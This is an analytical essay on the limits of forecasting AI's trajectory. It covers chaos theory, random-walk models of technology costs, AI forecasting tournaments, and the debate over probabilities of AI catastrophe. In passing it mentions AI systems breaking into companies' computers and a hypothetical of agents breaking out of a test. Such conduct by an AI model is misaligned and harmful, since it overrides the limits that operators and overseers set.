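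The essay's better argument comes from the study of alliances. With three powers, each has to consider what the other two might do together, and may wait for someone else to deal with a threat. But scholars of international relations have disagreed about whether this makes the world less stable, and the physics of three bodies can't settle the question. In 1964, Kenneth Waltz argued that two great powers were safer than several, while Karl Deutsch and David Singer argued the opposite, because more powers meant more cross-cutting ties.

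For AI's trajectory as a whole, the three bodies would naturally be technology, society and AI systems. Technology and society have long shaped each other, since people fund research and its results change how they live. AI systems would be the third body because they now act on both the others. They speed up the research that produces new technology, and they trade, write, give advice and sometimes break into other companies' computers. Society's reactions in turn change the next AI systems.

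No author appears to have defended the analogy in exactly this form. *Three-Body Ecology*, by the pseudonymous writer memeticcowboy, comes near it with a human, an AI and their relationship, but it is about how one person and one AI interact. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (2026) is closer in substance. It models humans, AI systems and institutions as parts of one system that change each other. But it concludes that good governance makes the modelled system more stable, which is almost the opposite of what the analogy suggests. A third body can disturb or steady the other two, depending on how it responds to them.

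The version with technology, society and AI systems as the three bodies has two further weaknesses. The bodies overlap, because AI systems are a kind of technology and the companies that run them are part of society. The analogy also implies that the long run was predictable before AI systems arrived, which Popper and MacIntyre denied.

### Where society differs from three stars

Physicists know the law of gravity, and it doesn't change, so a three-body forecast can fail only because of errors in the starting measurements, rounding in the calculation or an outside disturbance. Nobody has equivalent equations for how a government responds to an AI accident, and the response may follow different rules after an election. A forecaster of AI could measure the present perfectly and still be wrong because the model was wrong, a kind of error that the rule for *T* doesn't include.

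Forecasts also have no effect on how planets move, whereas people may read a forecast and change course because of it. The historian Yuval Noah Harari distinguishes "level one" chaos, such as the weather, which predictions don't affect, from chaos that reacts to predictions. BusinessLIVE's *Rand's role as a risk barometer* (2018) uses this distinction to explain currency markets.

Chaos also differs from randomness in how fast errors grow. Watson's example of a random process is a drunk man who is trying to reach a door but takes each step in a random direction. After 100 steps he will typically be about ten steps from where he began, and after 400 steps about twenty. Knowing his starting point more precisely would hardly help predict where he ends up. In a chaotic system, an error that doubled with each step would be more than a thousand times larger after ten steps, but a more precise starting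 measurement would keep the forecast accurate for somewhat longer. Randomness may better describe some of the uncertainty in technology trends. The two can also combine, because a chaotic system amplifies any small random disturbance.

The analogy is least helpful when a forecaster wants to predict averages. Chaos makes the weather on a particular day unpredictable beyond a certain point. Heninger and Johnson, in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, put that point at about ten days, after which a simulation of the atmosphere does worse than the historical average for the place and date. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* cites research that puts the limit for local forecasts at 15 or 16 days, however good the data become. But chaos in the daily weather leaves much of the climate, the typical pattern of the weather, intact, so anyone can predict that Madrid will be warmer next July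 than next January.

A forecaster of AI could make the same distinction. The date a company cancels a model might depend on one bad test result, while the number of capable models released over five years might depend on the money and computing power available. Chaos in the cancellation date would not imply chaos in the number of releases.

But forecasters know Madrid's climate because they have records of many Julys. AI has only one history so far, and its early years may be a poor guide to its later ones. Heninger and Johnson also describe chaotic systems in which even the averages are unpredictable. In some, the typical pattern changes unpredictably over time. Others can settle into one of several patterns depending on how they start. If AI's trajectory were like this, a small event might determine whether the future held tight international controls or open competition, and forecasters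 could not tell which was coming by averaging past years.

It is also hard to show that a society is chaotic. AI Impacts notes that the best-understood examples of chaos are fluids, because scientists know their equations well enough to prove that they are chaotic. Proof is much harder for systems with many interacting parts. Changes in an animal population, for example, could come from chaos in the food web or from chaotic weather. Recordings of a whole brain's electrical activity are unpredictable, but researchers can rarely tell whether this is due to chaos or noise.

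AI Impacts thinks financial markets are probably chaotic to some extent, but it suggests a different model for them. Traders look for patterns and bet on them, which tends to make the patterns disappear. On this model, markets are hard to predict because traders remove whatever is predictable, which doesn't happen in a system of three stars.

### Steering without a long forecast

Heninger used pinball to argue that there are limits to what any intelligence can do, since it can't plan around the path of a ball it can't predict. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* goes further, concluding that superintelligent machines might be only slightly better than people at predicting and planning. That conclusion is too strong, because the paper treats chaos and the rapidly growing number of possibilities in games such as chess as typical of everything worth predicting. AI Impacts itself points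 out that people are bad at many things that don't seem inherently unpredictable, and that intelligence still gives some advantage where there is chaos.

The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman make the related argument that intelligence matters less for long-term goals than for short-term ones. They cite Swedish data in which doctors, judges and economists had higher cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. AI Impacts offers another explanation: leaders may also need qualities such as charisma, and employers or voters weigh these against intelligence.

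Readers of Heninger and Johnson's post raised a more basic objection, that people often control things they can't predict. For example, Heninger himself describes good pinball players catching the ball with the flippers and sending it up a ramp that returns it to the flippers. They never need to forecast a dozen bounces because they keep the ball away from the three disks, where its path is chaotic.

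Repeated correction can control even the chaotic part of a system. Suppose a player could nudge the ball after every second bounce, bringing its error back to a tenth of a millimetre. Two bounces multiply the error by 25, so the ball would never be more than about 2.5 mm off course before the next nudge. The nudges can be small because a chaotic system is so sensitive. One reader called such systems "steerable" for this reason, and another replied that this holds only with continuing intervention. AI Impacts makes the same point about the weather. People can partly influence it by seeding clouds, but to control it they would have to adjust their actions every day as new errors grew.

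This means that a government or company might keep AI's trajectory within acceptable limits without knowing where it will be in twenty years. It would have to notice and correct errors faster than they grow. OpenAI managed something like this with its training pause in September 2026, but legislatures are usually much slower.

Steering also becomes harder when several people try it at once. One of the readers noted that a small intervention may have no effect if others in the system quickly push back. In the autumn of 2026, the AI companies, Florida's attorney general and President Trump did not all push in the same direction, and a forecaster would have needed to know whose corrections would prevail.

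## The case that the main trends can still be forecast

Trend forecasters usually predict industry-wide figures, such as the total computing power bought or its price per unit, rather than which company, court or government will get its way. They argue that these figures are steadier than the events behind them, that a long trend already reflects society's past reactions, and that a rough forecast with a stated margin of error is more useful than none.

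### Why totals are steadier than single events

Suppose that 100 AI projects each make some progress in a year, and that any one of them typically differs from the average by 50%. If their setbacks are unrelated, these differences largely cancel out, and total progress is typically off by only 5% (50% divided by the square root of 100). Competition can make the total even steadier, because when one company withholds a model, its customers can buy a rival's, and the rival's gain partly offsets the company's loss.

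Averaging helps less when the same shock, such as a chip shortage or a new law, affects every project. If the projects' setbacks have a correlation of just 0.1, the typical error rises to about 17%, and adding more projects can't bring it below about 16%. The correlation in AI may well be higher, because a few companies lead the field and depend on similar chips. But the total is easier to forecast than any one company's plans. For example, OpenAI's training pause in September 2026 did not apply to its rivals.

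Trend forecasters can also reply that their forecasts already account for such reactions. Any long record of a technology's cost comes from years when buyers, competitors and governments were responding to it, so extending the record assumes that they will keep responding about as strongly as before. This applies only to the kinds of response in the record, though. Governments have never imposed a worldwide halt on AI training, so no AI trend includes the effect of one.

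### Technology as a random walk

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested how well past cost trends predict later ones. They started from a general form of Moore's law, in which a technology's cost falls by a roughly constant percentage each year. If *y* is the natural logarithm of the cost, a constant percentage fall makes *y* a straight line. Real costs also move for reasons nobody foresees, so their model adds a random shock:

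y_t = y_(t−1) + μ + n_t.

Here μ, the drift, is the average yearly change, and n_t is the shock in year *t*, with a standard deviation of *K*. This is a random walk with drift, like Watson's drunk man on a moving walkway. Shocks don't fade in this model, so if a shortage raises the cost one year, the next year's change starts from the higher level.

To make a forecast, Farmer and Lafond take the latest cost, estimate the drift as the average change over the past *m* years, and extend it over the lead time, τ. This can go wrong in two ways. New shocks arrive every year, and because the variances of independent shocks add up, τ years of them contribute K²τ to the variance of the error. The estimated drift is also slightly wrong, because past shocks affected it. An average of *m* yearly changes has a variance of K²/m. The forecast repeats that mistake every year, which multiplies the error by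 τ and its variance by τ². Together,

error variance ≈ K²(τ + τ²/m).

With ten years of data (*m* = 10) and shocks of roughly 20% a year (*K* = 0.2), the errors are as follows.

| Lead time | Variance from new shocks | Variance from the wrong drift | Standard error of *y* | The same error as a factor in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.04 | 0.004 | 0.21 | 1.2 |
| 10 years | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.89 | 2.4 |
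| 20 years | 0.80 | 1.60 | 1.55 | 4.7 |

About two times in three, the true cost in twenty years will be within a factor of 4.7 of the forecast. The 95% range is much wider, a factor of about 22 in either direction. At first, new shocks cause most of the error. Error in the estimated trend contributes as much once the forecast reaches as far ahead as the record goes back, and it contributes more after that.

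These factors look less bad for a technology that improves quickly. For transistors, Farmer and Lafond estimate a drift of −0.50, meaning that the cost fell by about 39% a year, and a *K* of 0.24. With ten years of data, the standard error of a ten-year forecast would be a factor of 2.9. But transistor costs fell by that factor in just over two years, so a forecast of when they would reach a given level would typically be off by about two years.

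### Testing the formula on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by making forecasts from past dates and comparing them with what happened. They used data on 53 technologies, including DNA sequencing and Japanese beer, and based each forecast on only six years of costs. They made 6,391 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead.

The errors grew with lead time much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond could match them by allowing for persistence, meaning that one year's shock tends to carry over into the next. In the worked example, their correction hardly changes the error at one year but raises the factor at twenty years from 4.7 to about 8.

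The formula also assumes that the drift and *K* stay the same, with no regime change. Several of the real cost records contained breaks in trend. Farmer and Lafond left them in, so the measured errors include their effect, and concluded that breaks were not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. This is the most important result for trend forecasters because it comes from data that include the kind of disruption their critics describe.

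Farmer and Lafond's finding may not carry over fully to AI. They began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that had not clearly improved over their whole record, including nuclear power, which became more expensive. Someone forecasting in 1970 could not have known to leave nuclear power out. In forecasts more than 11 years ahead, progress also tended to be slightly slower than predicted, although few records were long enough to test this.

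Technologies that improved faster were also noisier. *K* was 0.02 for American milk and 0.83 for DNA sequencing, which improved fastest. AI has improved quickly, so a *K* of 0.2 may be too low for it. AI's records are also short. METR's task horizons, for example, go back only to 2019. Cutting the record in the worked example from ten years to five raises the standard error at ten years from 0.89 to 1.10, even if the forecaster knows *K* exactly. All 53 records are of costs or prices, so they don't show that anyone could have predicted what people would do with cheaper transistors.

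Knowing more about an industry may improve forecasts less than one would expect. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares Moore's law with Wright's law, which predicts a technology's cost from the total number of units made so far. Wright's law was only slightly more accurate. When one law missed badly, the other usually missed in the same direction by a similar amount, partly because the two laws give similar forecasts when production grows at a steady rate.

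### What a rough forecast is good for

After inflation, the price of solar modules fell by a factor of about 2,330 between 1956 and 2013. Using the later part of this record, Farmer and Lafond estimated a probability of about 5% that modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. They then considered a rival technology that cost a third as much in 2013 and had no downward trend. If the rival's price stayed constant, their formula would give solar an even chance of being cheaper after 11 years and nearly an 80% chance after 20.

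An energy company could use these numbers even though the error in the price is large. It has to decide what to build whether or not it makes a forecast, and building a plant that uses the rival technology is a bet that solar will stay more expensive. Farmer and Lafond add that a single number without an error range can be dangerous if people take it too seriously. Expert opinion, the usual alternative, can also be wrong. For several decades, forecasts of nuclear power costs in the United States were too low by a factor of about three.

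### AI systems as forecasters

Cost trends don't settle the political questions that Nardo thinks now matter most. Forecasters usually answer those questions case by case, and AI could make their forecasts better and much cheaper. Metaculus (2026), a forecasting platform, projected in February that AI systems could overtake its professional forecasters by mid-2027.

In the platform's spring tournament, 173 AI programs answered 297 questions whose outcomes were known by May. Some were yes-or-no questions, such as whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing before 15 March. Others involved choosing from a list or predicting a number, such as Tesla's first-quarter deliveries. Ten professionals answered 99 of the same questions. Metaculus compared the professionals as a team with a team of the ten best programs, using a score where zero means the two teams did equally well.

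The programs scored −1.25, up from −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. They beat the professionals on questions about numbers and lost on the other two types, but the samples were small. The programs came closer still in the summer tournament, scoring −0.26, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*).

Extending the earlier tournament scores would not have predicted this. The programs scored −11.3, −8.9, −17.7 and −20.03 in the four tournaments from the third quarter of 2024 to the second quarter of 2025, so a line through those results would have shown them falling further behind. Metaculus based its February projection on a separate leaderboard, which tracks the scores of many AI models given the same instructions. A trend forecaster has to choose which record to extend, and a few noisy results can suggest the wrong trend.

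People and AIs compete directly in the Metaculus Cup, a four-month forecasting contest. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that an AI won it for the first time on 5 September 2026, and that other AIs came second and fifth. The questions included the price of Brent crude oil and whether any American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that in July, forecasters on Metaculus had put the chance of an AI winning that cup at 15%.

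ForecastBench, a separate test, gives similar results. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs it, announced in July that AI had probably caught up with superforecasters (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Harford (2026) reports scores of 68.9 for the typical superforecaster, 68.8 for the best AI and 62.8 for ordinary people. Answering 50% to every question would score 50, and always being certain and right would score 100, so superforecasters and the best AI are both closer to guessing than to perfection. The comparison between them is also indirect, because the superforecasters answered their questions in 2024 and the AI systems are answering different ones now. The organisers adjust for difficulty but acknowledge that the adjustment becomes less reliable with time.

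FutureSearch, a forecasting start-up, sells AI forecasts that take about ten minutes and cost a few dollars, while a team of superforecasters can charge more than $10,000 and take a week. With AI forecasts, a planner could ask about thousands of possible reactions to a new AI system and ask again after every incident. Most of these questions would be conditional, such as what Congress would do if another company's agents broke out of a test. Astral Codex Ten reports that about a year ago, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts at the institute think the systems have improved but are still worse than the best human forecasters.

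### Sunstein on the limits of AI prediction

The Harvard law professor Cass Sunstein doubts that better AI can remove the main obstacle to forecasting. His working paper, summarised in The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously*, compares AI forecasters with twentieth-century central planners. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that planners could never gather all the information they needed, and Sunstein thinks AI has the same problem. Some outcomes, such as a coin toss, depend on too many small influences to measure. Others come from complex systems whose parts affect one another, and these are even harder to predict.

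Sunstein's main example is a competition in which 160 teams of researchers used machine learning to predict what would happen to families with unmarried parents. The teams had years of unusually rich data, but their models did only slightly better than chance. He also discusses predicting whether two particular people will fall in love, which might depend on that morning's weather or on something from childhood.

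A trend forecaster can accept all of this, because Sunstein's examples are individual coin tosses, families and couples. Nobody can say who will marry whom, but a country's marriage rate next year is fairly easy to predict. His argument is more damaging to trend forecasts where AI's trajectory depends on a few people, for example if two presidents had to agree on a treaty. Sunstein concedes that AI may give accurate ranges of probability even for complex systems, and that some of these ranges will narrow as AI improves, though he thinks others never will.

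The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will not forecast geopolitics meaningfully better than trained people, who they think are already close to the limit of what anyone can foresee. Their prediction could help to test this. The results of 2026 fit their view, but they would look much the same if AI were passing the human level and still improving. In July, a post on Astral Codex Ten predicted that it would be clear within two years which explanation is right.

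### From months to decades

Neither Metaculus competition tested forecasts more than a few months ahead, and skill at that range may not carry over to decades. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, points out that people who forecast the near future learn to expect little change, and this habit could mislead them about the distant future. Suppose a law has a 2% chance of changing in any given month. Someone who bets that it will stay the same for the next month will be right 98% of the time, but a bet that it will stay the same for twenty years will succeed less than 1% of the time.

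AI forecasters can have this habit built in. Metaculus's standard instructions for the forecasting programs it runs itself include the line "good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo outcome". This advice is sensible for questions that close within months but could be poor for one that closes in 2046.

Long-range forecasters also get very little practice. Someone who answers monthly questions can learn from twelve results a year, while someone who forecasts twenty years ahead may see two or three in a career. They could learn from old forecasts instead, but Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, notes that many are too imprecise to be judged true or false. Developers of AI forecasters can test them on past events by giving them only the data available at the time. A twenty-year test would require a system that had no information about the past two decades, but today's language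 models are trained on text that describes those years.

Astral Codex Ten asked two AI forecasters how likely it was that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. FutureSearch's system answered 7%, and a system from Preseen, another start-up, answered 8.8%. A human superforecaster said 5–10%. The three may agree because they are right or because they share the same habits, and nobody can check until 2040. FutureSearch's system said that halving colds would be extraordinarily hard "without transformative AI acceleration", so its reasoning left out much of what would make 2040 hard to forecast.

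## The case against relying on long-run forecasts

Nobody can check a forecast for 2040 until 2040, so some people argue against relying on such forecasts. They disagree about what to do instead. The economist Tyler Cowen concludes that AI development should go ahead, while Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should choose policies that don't depend on a forecast.

### Cowen's argument for going ahead

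In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, Cowen (2023) writes that nobody at the start of printing had any real idea of the changes it would bring. The press helped bring about the scientific and industrial revolutions, but it also spread the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao. People did no better at foreseeing the effects of fire or fossil fuels. Cowen thinks people can predict the short-term effects of such technologies imperfectly, but can't predict the medium- or long-term effects.

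He therefore recommends "radical agnosticism", which means treating every specific story about AI's distant future as unlikely, including the one in which it kills everyone. He also thinks arguing about such stories makes people too pessimistic, because it is easier to describe how a society could be destroyed than how its many parts would adjust.

This alone doesn't support going ahead, since, as Cowen acknowledges, someone with no idea whether a plane would land safely might refuse to board it. He replies that staying on the ground isn't an option. Most living Americans have known only an unusual period of American dominance without radical technological change, and he expects that period to end whatever happens with AI. He would rather face the upheaval with the benefits of cheap intelligence, which could also help against other threats to humanity. He adds that waiting would favour China,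 and he sees no prospect of international cooperation. He still supports AI safety work and has funded some.

Most of the argument rests on these extra premises, and several of them are forecasts. Cowen expects AI's benefits to considerably outweigh its harms, which is a prediction about at least the medium term. The example of printing also depends on hindsight. Someone in 1450 who couldn't foresee the effects of the press couldn't have known they would be good on balance. Any such historical example also has to come from a technology that humanity survived.

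Cowen's later writing also makes predictions. In *AI Will Change What It Is to Be Human. Are We Ready?*, Cowen and Balwit (2025) say that AI could bring unprecedented flourishing and will cause a crisis over what it means to be a person.

### Alexander's reply

Scott Alexander, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, answered Cowen in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. The fallacy is to reason that because nobody has any idea what will happen, things will be fine. If astronomers saw a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth, nobody could say what it would do, but that would be no reason to relax.

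Alexander considers two ways to improve Cowen's argument and finds problems with both. The first is that the risk of extinction is low because new things hardly ever kill humanity. This depends on which past events count as similar. None of the hundred or so major inventions since the beginning of farming has killed everyone, which suggests a risk near 0%. But Alexander also counts about a dozen occasions when a more intelligent human species arose from an older one, and says it wiped out its predecessor each time, which suggests a risk near 100%. The second argument is that the risk is low because extinction is only one of a hundred possible futures. Alexander replies that anyone could make it look lower still by dividing the other futures more finely.

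He then makes a similar mistake by saying that someone who knows nothing about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. "AI will kill everyone", "AI will make everyone rich" and "AI will change very little" can't all have a probability of 50%, since at most one of them can be true. But his criticism of Cowen depends only on the point that ignorance doesn't favour good outcomes.

A decision also implies something about probabilities, even if nobody states them. Suppose that going ahead with AI brings a benefit *B*, unless a catastrophe with probability *p* brings a loss *L* instead. If holding off is worth nothing either way, going ahead has the higher expected value only when

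(1 − p)B > pL, which means p < B/(B + L).

If the catastrophe would be 49 times as bad as the benefit is good, the threshold for going ahead is a 2% risk. A government that goes ahead is acting as though the risk is below 2%, whether or not it names a number. Cowen's claim that the stable period is ending anyway raises the threshold but doesn't remove it. If holding off would do as much harm as AI's benefits would do good, the threshold becomes 4%.

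Some warnings about AI concern how a particular system will fail, and Cowen's examples don't apply to those. A reader commenting on *Response to Tyler Cowen’s Existential Risk* points out that engineers don't need to know how nuclear power will change society to predict that a certain design of nuclear plant might melt down.

### When a probability carries no information

Alexander asked Cowen for the probability that AI would cause human extinction, and gave his own estimate of 33%. Narayanan and Kapoor have the best answer to this. They largely agree with Alexander that people can, in principle, assign probabilities to unique events. But in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, from their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, they argue that existing estimates of extinction from AI are too poorly supported to guide governments.

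A forecaster can justify a probability with a reliable theory or with a reference class, which is a set of similar past events. Car insurers, for example, use past accidents. Estimates of asteroid risk use both, because astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to the frequency of large ones and use physics to estimate how large an impact would be catastrophic. For AI, people have proposed reference classes such as animal extinctions and the industrial revolution. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that these provide no evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. There is also no theory to calculate from, so forecasters can rely only on personal judgement.

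Long-run forecasts of AI risk differ widely. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100. A quarter of the experts said 12% or more, and a quarter said 0.25% or less. The median superforecaster said 0.38%. The participants had months to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

Track records usually help to show whom to trust, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that they can't do so for very rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, with all probabilities from 0 to 1 equally common. One always reports the truth. The other does too, except that she never goes below a floor, ε, of 1%, so she greatly exaggerates the rarest risks. The two differ only on the small share ε of events that fall below the floor. On those events, the first forecaster's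 average lead is roughly proportional to ε under the logarithmic score, a standard way of grading forecasts. Spread over all the questions, it is roughly proportional to ε². The effect of luck on an average over *N* questions shrinks only as 1/√*N*, so telling the forecasters apart takes about

N ≈ 1/ε⁴

questions, or a hundred million. With the Brier score, which grades forecasts by their squared errors, it takes about a trillion.

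These numbers are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, and luck on ordinary events makes the difference between them harder to detect. If they answered the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough under the logarithmic score, or about 1,000 if every event had a true probability below 1%. But nobody has 1,000 settled questions about disasters comparable to losing control of AI.

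Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. The logarithmic score imposes an infinite penalty for giving 0% to something that happens, so unsure forecasters do better to err on the high side. People who fear AI may also be more likely to take up forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor grant that forecasters might underestimate the risk for other reasons, but leave those reasons aside because they think people who want to restrict freedom must justify their numbers. According to the podcast description in Cowen (2023), *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, Cowen similarly thinks the worriers are too willing to give the state more power because of an uncertain risk. This argument is about who bears the burden of proof, so it isn't evidence that the risk is low.

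Alexander's more recent figures partly support the critics. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* (2026), he puts the risk at about 20%. He sees a 40% chance that the United States and China will agree on a well-designed pause in time, and he thinks this should lower his figure by a few points. He reports 20% whether or not he accounts for a pause, partly because people dislike very exact numbers. He also admits he may be attached to 20% because it sounds neither too high nor too low.

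But the same post shows how rough numbers can be useful even if they aren't accurate. Alexander makes up what he calls "fake numbers" for a 30-year pause, giving a 5% chance each to humanity destroying itself in that time through bioweapons, nuclear war or social decline. Together these come to nearly 15%, not far below his figure for AI. The length of the pause therefore matters, and although he still favours a long one, he is less confident about it than about a five-year pause, which he thinks is an easy choice.

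A single probability of catastrophe can't show what a policy would achieve, as one of Narayanan and Kapoor's readers noted. For an asteroid, forecasters can estimate the risk if nobody acts. For AI, it is unclear what "if nobody acts" would mean, because AI exists only if people build it, and companies already try to make their systems controllable because customers want that.

### Laws of progress and surveys of experts

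Forecasters who distrust personal guesses often look for a law in the history of technology. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes an early attempt by the American historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 proposed a "Law of Acceleration" based on how quickly coal output doubled. He later extended it to human thought, and predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 or earlier.

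The inventor Ray Kurzweil developed the best-known modern version. He accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, which climbs steeply and then levels off, but argues that newer technologies keep replacing older ones, so overall progress stays exponential. Theodore Modis, whose data Kurzweil used, replied that Kurzweil had mistaken the middle of an S-curve for endless growth. Modis's own method could fail too. In 2005 he fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at about 72%, but use in the United States has reached about 92%. Early in a technology's growth, the data often fit both kinds of curve, so the choice between them depends on what the forecaster already believes.

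The philosopher Nick Bostrom rejected arguments like Kurzweil's in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) and used surveys of experts instead. Fisher and Severini object that people who answer a survey about the date of AGI probably take AGI seriously already. They note that only 31% of those asked responded, and about 68% of the respondents came from conferences the pollsters had run.

One argument against relying on long-run forecasts is that the dispute over AI's future depends on questions science can't settle, including whether a machine can be truly intelligent and whether technological progress will keep accelerating. This argument is overstated. Machines that can do people's jobs will affect society whether or not philosophers call them intelligent. Researchers can also measure whether AI progress is speeding up, as METR did for Anthropic's models, although a few years of data can't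 show how long the acceleration will last.

Their argument about how people use these predictions is more convincing. Companies and governments that think AGI is inevitable have a strong reason to build it first, and their race makes AGI more likely. A prediction could come true this way even if the evidence for it was poor. Cowen's claim that "we already have taken the plunge" may work similarly, since people who believe it have less reason to try to stop.

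### Resilience and its limits

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for Columbia University's Knight Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that help, or at least do no harm, if the assumptions behind them are wrong. They mainly want to build resilience, a society's capacity to cope with harm. They would fund research on AI's risks, protect whistleblowers, require developers to report incidents and build early-warning systems. They expect these measures to help whether AI remains an ordinary technology or becomes superintelligent, so a government could adopt them without deciding which is more likely. LawAI, a legal research organisation, similarly argues for keeping options open under uncertainty.

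Research might also settle some of the uncertainty. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, until better measurements resolved the question. Narayanan and Kapoor think the danger of AI catastrophically pursuing the wrong goals could be similar, because research may show that the true risk is zero. They contrast this with the risk of nuclear war, which depends on events that haven't happened yet.

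However, some decisions force a government to bet on one future. Letting anyone download powerful models spreads the means of defence and avoids dependence on a few companies, but it could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. Limiting such models to a few companies has the opposite advantages and dangers. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend cautiously promoting openness and being ready to change course. Their advice still relies on a forecast, since they acknowledge assuming that AI is similar enough to past technologies to follow the same patterns. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* disputes this, arguing that AI could be unlike earlier technologies even if its effects are gradual at first.

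A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter made a related objection, arguing that if policies should help even when the risk of catastrophe is negligible, they should also help when it is high. The reader added that someone who distrusts forecasts of catastrophe shouldn't be confident, as Narayanan and Kapoor are, that restricting AI would make catastrophe more likely.

Their tone has changed somewhat since 2025. In slides based on that essay, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan summed up the world's readiness for catastrophic risks with "We have work to do but we're on track." In May 2026, he and Kapoor wrote in the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that they didn't expect the transition to be smooth by default. They said cyberattacks were a real risk to schools, hospitals and power grids. Attackers can use a new AI system at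 once, without the years a business may need to reorganise around it. They now say restricting access to the most advanced systems might help in the short run.

They still prefer resilience, partly because they fear that emergency powers would grow with each new technology. The US government once tried to restrict encryption software, which later made online banking possible. They also argue that restrictions can gain a few months at most, because the best openly available models are only months behind the best closed ones.

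That last argument also depends on a forecast, but one that people can check within a year. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of this kind, because forecasters can build up a track record on them, but they want the milestones to be meaningful. Metaculus forecasters once gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the number but thought it mattered little for policy, because the question defined intelligence by graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. They think exam results don't even show whether AI will replace workers.

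## How well technical and social forecasts have done

Enough short-range AI forecasts have reached their target dates to test Nardo's claim that forecasters have predicted the technology well and politics and culture badly. The record of social forecasts is longer, because researchers were checking predictions about families and governments long before anyone made predictions about chatbots.

### Families and governments

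The Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, Sunstein's main example, used data on more than 4,200 American families. Researchers had interviewed them six times between a child's birth and age 15. The 160 teams saw the data up to age nine and tried to predict six outcomes at 15, such as the child's school grades and whether the household had suffered material hardship. Researchers often score such predictions with

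R² = 1 − (the model's squared errors) / (the squared errors from always predicting the average).

A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the model did no better than predicting the average. According to *Combining the Strengths of Dutch Survey and Register Data* (2024), even the best models did only slightly better than predicting the average or using a four-variable formula designed by a subject expert.

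The organisers might have picked six hard outcomes, so Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues used the same survey to predict 484 outcomes in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds* (2026). With over 15,000 variables available, they trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome. Most outcomes were not very predictable. Some were much more predictable than others, but even for those the elaborate models typically did little better than a very simple procedure.

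A forecast can be accurate without showing any skill. Anyone can predict an adult's height next year, because it hardly changes. Forecasters show skill only when they beat a simple rule, such as assuming that nothing will change, and few people who grade AI forecasts compare them with one.

Researchers disagree about why the models did so badly. Scientists may not understand child development well enough, a few thousand families may be too few for machine learning, or the outcomes may be inherently unpredictable. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025), a review, favours the last explanation because the teams' errors were strikingly similar. But all the teams had the same data, so their errors could also have been similar because the survey had missed something important. The review's stronger argument is that no model could take account of what happened to a family in the six years between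 the last data and the outcomes.

Trend forecasters can reply, as they did to Sunstein, that totals are easier to predict than single lives. Political forecasts are closer to the questions people ask about AI. The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied 27,450 predictions by 284 experts. *Don't Feel Bad If You Can't Predict the Future*, in Communications of the ACM, relies on Dan Gardner's account of the study and reports that the experts did no better than random guessing, though cautious experts did slightly better than chance and famous ones tended to do worse. Tetlock graded only claims precise enough to test, such as a prediction that unemployment would be under 10% in five years.

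Long-range forecasts of technology have also failed. In the 1960s, researchers at MIT expected computing to be sold like electricity by the 1980s, about 30 years too early. In 1892, 74 prominent people described the world of 1992 for the American Press Association. They expected smaller governments and an end to war, but also that people would travel mainly by railway and pneumatic tube, and none foresaw the computer. If technical forecasts are more reliable than social ones, that is probably true over years rather than over a century.

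### Kokotajlo's 2021 story about 2026

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story of 2022 to 2026. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), an independent review, grades 35 of its claims about 2022 to 2024. Its yearly figures add up to 19 right, 9 ambiguous or partly right and 7 wrong. The share that was fully right fell from 78% for 2022 to 50% for 2023 and 44% for 2024. The reviewer had the impression that the technical claims were more accurate than the social ones, but spent about an hour on the grades and relied mostly on intuition.

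Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, interviewed Kokotajlo about his whole forecast for the magazine *Asterisk*. His best technical prediction was the order of events. He expected text-predicting programs to become chatbots, then to write "notes to self" before answering, and then to work together as teams of agents. At each step he asked what people would obviously do next with the technology they had. He thinks he was lucky with the exact years. He also expected the largest training run of 2024 to use about 5 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Training Grok-2, a large model from that year, took about 3 × 10²⁵.

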